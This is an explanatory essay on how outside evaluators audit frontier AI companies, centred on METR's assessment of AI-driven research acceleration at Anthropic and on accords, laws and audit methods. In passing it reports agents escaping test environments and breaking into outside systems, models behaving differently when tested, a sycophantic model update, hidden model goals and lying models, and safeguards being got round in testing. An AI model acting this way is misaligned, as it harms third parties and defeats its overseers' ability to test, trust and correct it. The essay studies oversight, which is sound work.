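The new assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), the computing power used for training, staff numbers and employees' use of AI.

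The benchmark data covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR also wanted to know when each model had become available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that outsiders usually learn about a model when it goes on sale, but by then it may have been helping to build its successor for some time.

METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it could not test them itself. It was like an inspector who reads the tank company's valve test results and questions its engineers but does not heat any valves. A dishonest or careless answer could have misled METR, though 15 interviews and several kinds of data gave it some chance of noticing an inconsistency. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it still gave METR more access than METR had expected.

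Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. The split matters to anyone worried about the speed of AI research, since a doubling of progress is less alarming if safety research is keeping up. METR disclosed that the check had been planned, so readers know the question is open.

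METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. It had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them, as it explained in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

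### How much faster Anthropic was improving its models

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

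METR based this judgement partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale designed by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

The 95% confidence interval for this figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions needed to put easy and hard tasks on one scale. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. In the example, scores could be rising by 11 to 29 points a year. At 11 points, the rate would hardly have changed, so the benchmarks alone do not establish that progress has doubled.

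When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later improvement look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case adding the rivals' scores could hide a real acceleration. METR also noted that Anthropic's models now score so well on many benchmarks that these can measure little further improvement.

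Other evidence suggested that the change was lasting. The newest unreleased models had continued the faster trend, which made it less likely that the change was a single lucky jump in late 2025.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. If progress has doubled, AI has added about four-fifths of the old rate, and progress without that added help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI has added about a quarter of the old rate, and progress without that help would be about 1.06 times the old rate.

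The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much credit AI deserved. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Setting up experiments faster may not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers may still have to wait for training runs and their ideas may fail.

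METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

### What Anthropic had told the public in August

Anthropic had said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet" by "a factor of 2".

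METR read a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought describing this as about two would have been more informative than below two.

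The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could not have guessed how close the estimate was to the limit. Suppose the tank company announced that fewer than one valve in ten had failed, when its best estimate was just under one in ten and it thought the true rate might be higher. The announcement would be accurate, but residents who had imagined a 2% failure rate would still be badly misinformed.

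Anthropic's August statement and METR's later finding use different comparisons, so the finding does not prove the statement false. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared the recent rate of progress with an earlier one. If that rate doubled, but would have risen to 1.2 times the old rate without AI's added help, the added help made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. AI's total effect would be somewhat larger, because researchers already had some help from it before October 2025.

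| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| "Not yet" 2 | Anthropic's research with AI, compared with the same research without it (public report, August) |
| Just below 2 | The same comparison (private report) |
| 1.97 | The acceleration implied by one leading indicator in the private report, as METR calculated it |
| About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising | METR's overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
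| 1.9 | The growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| 1.4 | The growth of benchmark scores when METR included other developers' models |
| About 12 | Employees' average guess at how much faster AI made their own work |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set.

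METR published that disagreement on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned. If the rate of progress had doubled, those 16 weeks contained about 32 weeks of progress at the old rate. Brinsa argues that when a model helps to build its successor, people outside the company could still influence what happens next during the time between an internal advance and its disclosure. A four-month review is therefore less useful as AI research gets faster, even if the reviewers are just as careful.

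The public still learned much from METR that Anthropic had not volunteered: how close the private estimate was to two, that the faster trend continued in unreleased models, and that the company might have missed its own warning sign.

### The evidence that readers cannot see

METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in method that produce a better model from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that this table and its comments elsewhere covered every redaction important to its conclusions, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

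This is much better than an ordinary redacted file, in which a blacked-out paragraph might contain anything. A reader knows, for example, that METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and that these estimates mattered, but not what they were or whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion from them.

Another expert might well have interpreted the evidence differently. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. A competent and honest evaluator can pass on the meaning of clear evidence without much loss, but when evidence is ambiguous, the public needs several groups to argue about it, as Kohn and Franke did about the plutonium tests on Rongelap. METR's staff were the only outsiders who could join the argument about the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledged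 that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica thinks METR's central finding is significant despite its limits. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, although he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear. Readers cannot tell from the published evidence how seriously to take these predictions, because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also gave no acceleration figures for the separate stages of training, which might have shown whether one slow stage was likely to delay the rest.

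Outsiders can correct mistakes about published evidence. Mowshowitz described the range from 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, though METR had only said that figures near those values would not surprise it. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) misread the same range as a warning that progress could speed up further by that much. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a fair summary but leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Anyone can check these accounts against METR's own words. But if METR misread a table that Anthropic then redacted, probably only Anthropic could correct the mistake, and it would have little reason to do so if the mistake made it look safer.

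### The case for redaction

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy as responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to develop AI faster.

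This concern applies mainly to the company's methods, but it can also apply to numbers alone. If Anthropic revealed that one stage of training had improved much more than the others, rivals would know where to look for similar gains.

METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. Keeping the redacted details secret also protects Anthropic's profits, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Drexler and Polacek could test insurers' explanation for private credit ratings because a rule change had affected some insurers more than others, but nobody has found a comparable test for Anthropic's redactions.

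Liam Byrne, the British committee chair who asked for the full report, wanted Anthropic to justify each redaction if it refused, according to Faisal. The company gave one general reason for all the redactions. It called their effect on verification "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess", and said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Byrne replied that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

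A separate reason for each redaction would have been more useful, even if only METR could check it. METR could then have reported, for example, that it accepted the reason for hiding the training methods but not the one for hiding the forecasts, without revealing anything to a rival developer.

Sharing secrets with an evaluator also carries a security risk. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. A company could reasonably ask an evaluator to improve its security before showing it more, but the risk of theft would not justify hiding a finding from the public once the evaluator had seen the evidence.

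### METR's dependence on Anthropic

Anthropic says an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. It refuses payment, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing Anthropic's free tokens would probably not threaten its survival.

The possibility of a job at Anthropic is more troublesome. One member of the team had been discussing a role there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work. Kwak described regulators who hope for better-paid jobs with the firms they regulate. AI evaluators may face the same temptation, since their skills are useful to the companies they examine.

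METR depends on Anthropic mainly for information. It noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor in Gujarat who reported high pollution risked losing a fee, but METR risks losing evidence that it needs to do this kind of work and that even a large donation cannot replace.

METR's public criticism of Anthropic is some reassurance about its independence. It faulted the company's survey in May, and in November it disputed the company's position on the warning threshold and complained about the redactions. METR could still have been lenient on points nobody else can see, but an organisation that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have made these criticisms.

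### The terms Anthropic announced in October

On 15 October, two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company had promised stronger outside assessment in September, and had also made that promise by signing a White House accord. It had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors had, according to the Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

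Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued agreement, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's publications. It may require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential communications with lawyers and its models' architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. Readers would therefore gain an outside opinion on whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence, a question METR had not examined in its May review.

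These terms are narrower than the right Anthropic had in the November assessment, when it could redact anything that was not already public. It is less clear whether METR's readers would have seen the evidence they missed if these terms had applied then. Bottlenecks and forecasts do not obviously fit any of the three categories the company gave as examples. But in the same announcement, it named compute and training information as commercially sensitive and said it could not share everything relevant to its safety work. If the agreed categories cover information about training in general, Anthropic could still remove much of what it removed in November.

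Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company does. Employee-like access might achieve that, but it does not by itself close the gap between the evaluators and the public. Even if six researchers learned everything that Anthropic's own risk team knows about how fast its models are improving, the people exposed to the risk would still learn only what METR is allowed to publish.

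## Who appoints AI auditors and what they must be able to check

METR examined Anthropic because Anthropic gave it access, and most outside checks of AI companies begin the same way. In September 2026, six large American companies promised the president that each would hire an external auditor. They did not say whom they would hire, and most laws now in force also leave that choice to the companies. An auditor chosen by the company may do honest work, but other people have little reason to rely on its findings unless it could check the things the company might get wrong or prefer to hide.

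### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new official term for AI. The companies' signatories were the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments.

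Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers of checks that each company accepted. The company sets up controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks this too. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

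The auditor therefore has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a company designs a monitor to catch half of its models' hacking attempts, and the monitor catches half, it is operating as intended. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but the auditor reports to the board, and the published terms don't require it to tell the public what it found.

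The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies and the White House announced some. According to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026), each company should hire external auditors, form its internal team and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

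The companies may thus hire their auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors will apply. This could work well if the auditors help write demanding standards, but it also lets a company write standards it already knows it meets.

The accord does not say what qualifies an auditor, and Stan points out that it sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The consequences of breaking the promise are also unclear, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. A company could arguably keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December and then showing the auditor very little.

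The accord still got six competitors to commit publicly to outside scrutiny, which Congress had not done, and its text allows the commitments to become law later. Amodei called it only "a start", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation. The people exposed to the risk seem unwilling to leave the matter to the companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken days before the signing, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

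Trump also said he was considering a board of ten people to police AI safety. A president can claim a mandate from American voters that no company has, but the industry could influence his choices. The Straits Times also reported that OpenAI's Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

### What the law requires

European law goes furthest on AI audits. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that could cause serious harm on a large scale, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way for developers to comply. Fortune (2026) reports that the code requires developers to give external evaluators free access to test such models. The developer usually picks the evaluator. But under the Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts if a company's documents are inadequate or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious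 risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them. In principle they solve two problems that METR had at Anthropic, because a public authority chooses the examiner and can stop the product. They do less for people outside Europe, who may face the same risk but have no say over the Commission.

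California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a model, state how far outside evaluators were involved. If none were involved, it can comply by truthfully saying so. The law does address one issue in the dispute over METR's report by requiring a company that redacts a safety document to describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers.

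Companies must also report only a narrow set of events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the incident did not trigger a mandatory report under SB 53. The law's definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents' behaviour had begun during one.

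The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require large developers to have an independent audit every year and to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases hoped the audits would give the government insight into how companies use their models internally, which outsiders find especially hard to observe. The bill would also override the state laws' provisions on transparency, audits and incident reports. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

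The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, objects that third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is a reason to start with modest claims about what an audit proves, but a weaker reason to delay compulsory audits, because auditors are unlikely to develop the methods without access to the companies.

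### Government testers

Governments could do the audits themselves, and Britain and the United States employ people who know how. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States created a similar body within its standards agency, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Taxpayers fund both bodies, so neither depends on a developer's fees.

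The American and British institutes have both depended on developers for access. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test major new models before and after release. The British institute also works by agreement, and describes itself as a source of evidence, not a regulator. Neither can forbid a company to release a model.

The two institutes have published some useful results, including a November 2024 report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the model's skills in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get round its safeguards. In most of the American institute's attempts, the model gave answers that the safeguards should have blocked. Anyone could read the report, but it came out four weeks after Anthropic released the model, when people were already exposed to the risk.

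CAISI did not need permission to test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, because anyone can download them. CAISI's staff could run the same files as users and choose their own tests. A developer that releases its model this way can't control who examines it, though the release also creates dangers, because criminals can download the model too.

In June 2026 Trump gave the main role in reviewing new models to a different agency, the National Security Agency. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the NSA decides which models are advanced enough to qualify and sets up a process for developers to submit them voluntarily before release. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that CAISI had no role in the order and that the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, would not discuss why. The NSA has outstanding experts in computer security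 and may well find flaws that others would miss. But its collection of telephone records stayed hidden from voters for years, and a secret review would tell the public little about the risks that remain.

### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic has gone further than the accord by inviting evaluators to work inside the company. On 18 September 2026 it announced, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Accenture's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

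Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist for what independent evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks pooled or government money would be better, but will pay for the work directly because neither source exists yet. The evidence from Gujarat, where auditors became more honest when the factories stopped choosing and paying them, supports pooled or government funding over direct payment by the company.

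Accenture is too big to need the fee. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the firm would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. The firm's other business with Anthropic is a stronger reason to doubt its independence. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude and that the two companies would form a joint business group to help other firms use it. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture sells advice on using Claude, and a damaging report would make Claude harder to sell.

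American rules for financial auditors would probably not allow this. An accounting firm may sell professional services to a company it audits and buy that company's products as an ordinary customer, but it may not have other material business relationships with the company. The rules might permit Accenture's use of Claude Code, but probably not a joint business group.

Nonprofit evaluators have fewer commercial ties, but their staff may have worked for AI companies or hope to. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors disclose financial relationships and that people wait for a period before moving between a company and its auditor. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. But waiting periods would keep some of the best-qualified people out of a small profession. Brundage used to lead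 policy research at OpenAI and now runs a nonprofit that promotes audits.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would set minimum standards and accredit auditors. Developers who joined the scheme would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would choose the auditor for each audit rather than the developer doing so. Auditors would then have no reason to please a developer in the hope of being hired again.

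The scheme would be voluntary for developers, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring any company that sells AI to the government to join. The clearinghouse would also need protection from politicians. The proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and an administration that wanted faster AI development could accredit auditors who shared its view.

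An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that an independent nonprofit hold the money for audits, define who qualifies as an auditor, and approve a set of methods. Auditors would then not depend on payment from the company they assess. But if the whole fund came from the industry, auditors as a group would still have a reason to avoid alarming the industry.

Both plans focus on making auditors independent of the developer, but an independent auditor may still have no particular duty to the public. The people of Rongelap nominated three of the consultants who reviewed their island's safety. A clearinghouse could similarly let consumer groups, unions or a legislature name a member of each audit team. That member might be wrong, as one of the islanders' experts was, but would probably press questions that the others considered settled.

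### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problem after doing very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | How a particular system behaves, provided that information is correct | Yes, the best current practice |
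| AAL-2 | More non-public evidence, and less on the company's statements | Whether the company's wider practices support its safety claims | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with greater confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

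By this scale, even the best audits that companies could commission before the 31 December deadline will assume that the company is telling the truth about important facts. That assumption is reasonable for many purposes, and most companies probably do tell their auditors the truth, but readers need to know about it. When an auditor at the lowest level writes "the model is safe", they mean something like "the model is safe if the company's records are accurate", and that condition is often missing from headlines.

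METR's work at Anthropic does not fit neatly into one level. METR had access to staff and private data, which resembles AAL-2, but it had to take Anthropic's word for how the unreleased models performed. The levels would be more useful if auditors applied them to each conclusion separately, since an auditor may have excellent evidence about a company's use of computing power but poor evidence about how its models behave.

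*Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, who would gain work and influence if governments adopted its advice. But they acknowledge that nobody can yet deliver the two highest audit levels, which people trying to oversell their services would probably not admit.

### Is it the same model?

An auditor first has to confirm that the model it tests is the one people use. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, and it ranked second. Meta had called the entry experimental and had tuned it for conversation. The public version, which anyone could download, later ranked around thirtieth. A safety test of the wrong version could miss a danger in the version people use.

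An auditor can easily check whether the model files it tested are the same as those on the company's servers by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from the files, and it changes if anyone alters even one of the model's billions of numerical settings. Matching hashes do not show that the company answers its customers with those files, or that it has left the same safeguards switched on. To check that, the auditor could send the test questions through an ordinary customer account and see whether the answers differ from those in the test.

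Companies also use models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover this internal use because an auditor who examined only the public product would miss it.

### Are the records complete?

Checking that a document is genuine is much easier than discovering that another is missing. Suppose an auditor examines 60 of a company's safety tests, picked at random. If 5% of all the tests had alarming results, the chance that the sample would include none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The sample is therefore very likely to reveal the problem, but only if it was drawn from a complete list. If an employee left the alarming tests off the list, the auditor could examine every test on it and find nothing.

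To find omissions, an auditor has to compare records that different people keep for different purposes. The company's engineers record how long each computer chip was busy, and its safety staff record what they tested. If the chips did 100 units of work and the declared projects account for only 80, the auditor can ask about the other 20. Interviews can also reveal omissions. An auditor at Boeing who asked test pilots for their worst result in the simulator might have learned about the 10-second response that never reached the FAA.

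The investigation of the Hugging Face attack left little room for this sort of work. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had agreed to seven questions beforehand, and the researchers could not query the main model involved. They may have answered the seven questions well, but an investigator often does not know the most important question until they have read the records.

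### Do the tests resemble real use?

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers helped expose this by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. AI models present a similar problem even if the company is honest, because a model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently without anyone having designed it to.

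Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained access to the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Because these tests affected real people, an auditor should examine how models behave in actual work as well as in tests, for example by reviewing a random sample of the company's internal logs.

Auditors need to run a very large number of tests to detect rare failures. If an auditor runs n tests and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean tests, the model could still fail as often as about once in every 1,000 uses. If people used it ten million times a day, that would be about 10,000 failures a day. This calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, but an attacker who searches for a weakness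 will find failures much more often than a random sample would.

### What happens when the model changes?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the updated model agreed with users so readily that it endorsed some plainly bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Because OpenAI had changed an existing model rather than released a new one, an annual audit could have missed the change.

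The FRONTIER Act allows a year between audits and 30 days to publish, so an audit report could be about 13 months old before the next one replaced it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, at regular intervals. A new model or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and automated tests would look for smaller changes between reviews.

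Developers may alter a model's instructions or safeguards many times a month, too often for a full audit after each change, and it is hard to decide which changes should require one. If the company decides, it may describe a large change as a small one, as Boeing did with MCAS. A better rule would set measurable limits in advance. For instance, the company might have to call the auditor back if the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by more than a fixed amount or if the model gained access to a new kind of tool.

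### How much access is enough?

Auditors usually ask for more access than companies want to give. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure what additional access achieves. They compared it with two other resources: data (the number of questions an auditor may ask a model) and compute (in their experiments, the size of the program that analyses the answers).

They simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as the auditor. Each network received a different combination of the three resources. The lowest level of access provided only the audited model's output. Higher levels added the model's raw scores or the probabilities it gave to different words, and then the activity of its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. The researchers then looked for combinations that performed equally well. If an auditor with little access and a lot of data does as well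 as one with a lot of access and little data, the company and auditor can trade one resource for the other.

| The auditor's task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More data and compute |
| Detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers, especially early ones |
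| Detect lies by a language model | 4 models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer, with modest gains from data and compute |

The first result makes sense statistically, because an auditor can measure a gap in approval rates by submitting enough applications, without looking inside the model. Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of applicants from one group and 55% from another, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the auditor submits 50 applications from each group, the estimated gap has a margin of error of about 19 points, too large to establish that there is any gap. With 5,000 from each group, the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

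The second task is closer to an audit of a company that might cheat, and access to the model's internals was decisive in it. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with access to a model's internal settings and training data discovered its hidden goal, while a team that could only ask it questions did not. In negotiations, a company could offer an auditor unlimited questions instead of access to the model's internals. That offer might be generous if the auditor is measuring bias, but poor if the auditor doubts that the model's answers are real.

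Extra access sometimes failed to help the simulated auditors detect kinds of lies that they had not seen in training, although more compute still helped. Most of the models were tiny compared with commercial systems, and the lie detectors were used on models far smaller than the most advanced ones. The results are a good guide to how an auditor's needs vary with the task, but a regulator cannot use them to decide how much access an auditor of Google or OpenAI should have.

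### The case for limits

Companies have good reasons to refuse some requests. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary question-and-answer access to work out a model's design, extract some of its training data and train rival models on its responses. Someone who copied the model's files could do much more, including removing its safeguards. Such a theft would harm the people the audit is supposed to protect.

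The risk of a serious leak grows with the number of auditors. If each organisation with access had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, and the leaks were independent, ten such organisations would have an 18% chance of at least one. This favours having a few secure auditors, but the public is more likely to learn of a mistake if many people examine the evidence. Goyal and colleagues describe the same choice, between a small group of evaluators inside companies who see a great deal and a larger, more independent group outside who see less.

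Users' privacy also matters, because the most realistic evidence of how a model behaves comes from its work for customers, including conversations about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. That would protect customers, but the auditor would depend on the summary and would need to check the summarising system if the audited company supplied it.

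Many of these problems can be solved by letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, on its computers, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already let potential buyers inspect their secrets in much the same way. Limiting what auditors can take out of the building is easier to defend than limiting what they can see, because it reduces the risk of a leak without keeping them ignorant. The exception is access that would let an auditor change or copy the model, which few audits require.

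### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Even an auditor who can check everything achieves nothing if the company ignores the result. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for signs that companies take evaluation results into account. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and other evaluators had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about advanced models.

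They classed 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible danger under the developers' own safety frameworks. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met their criteria for a significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. To count, a response had to be a concrete step, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding.

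The true rate of inaction is probably lower than 86%. A company that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not having responded, and it might have a good reason to stay quiet, such as not wanting to draw attackers to customers still using the old version. Some findings may also concern models the company was about to replace. But without a documented response, people exposed to the risk can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw.

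Governments did little to close the gap. The Belfer Center researchers found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings (19%). Only one case involved binding action, whereas Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity.

The researchers recommend formal procedures like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where a serious finding leads to a response, a repair and a later check that the repair worked. The companies that signed the accord could adopt a simple version without waiting for a law. Each could promise to answer every serious finding in writing within, say, 30 days, and let the auditor publish its judgment of whether the problem was fixed. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general already keeps a public record of its open recommendations.
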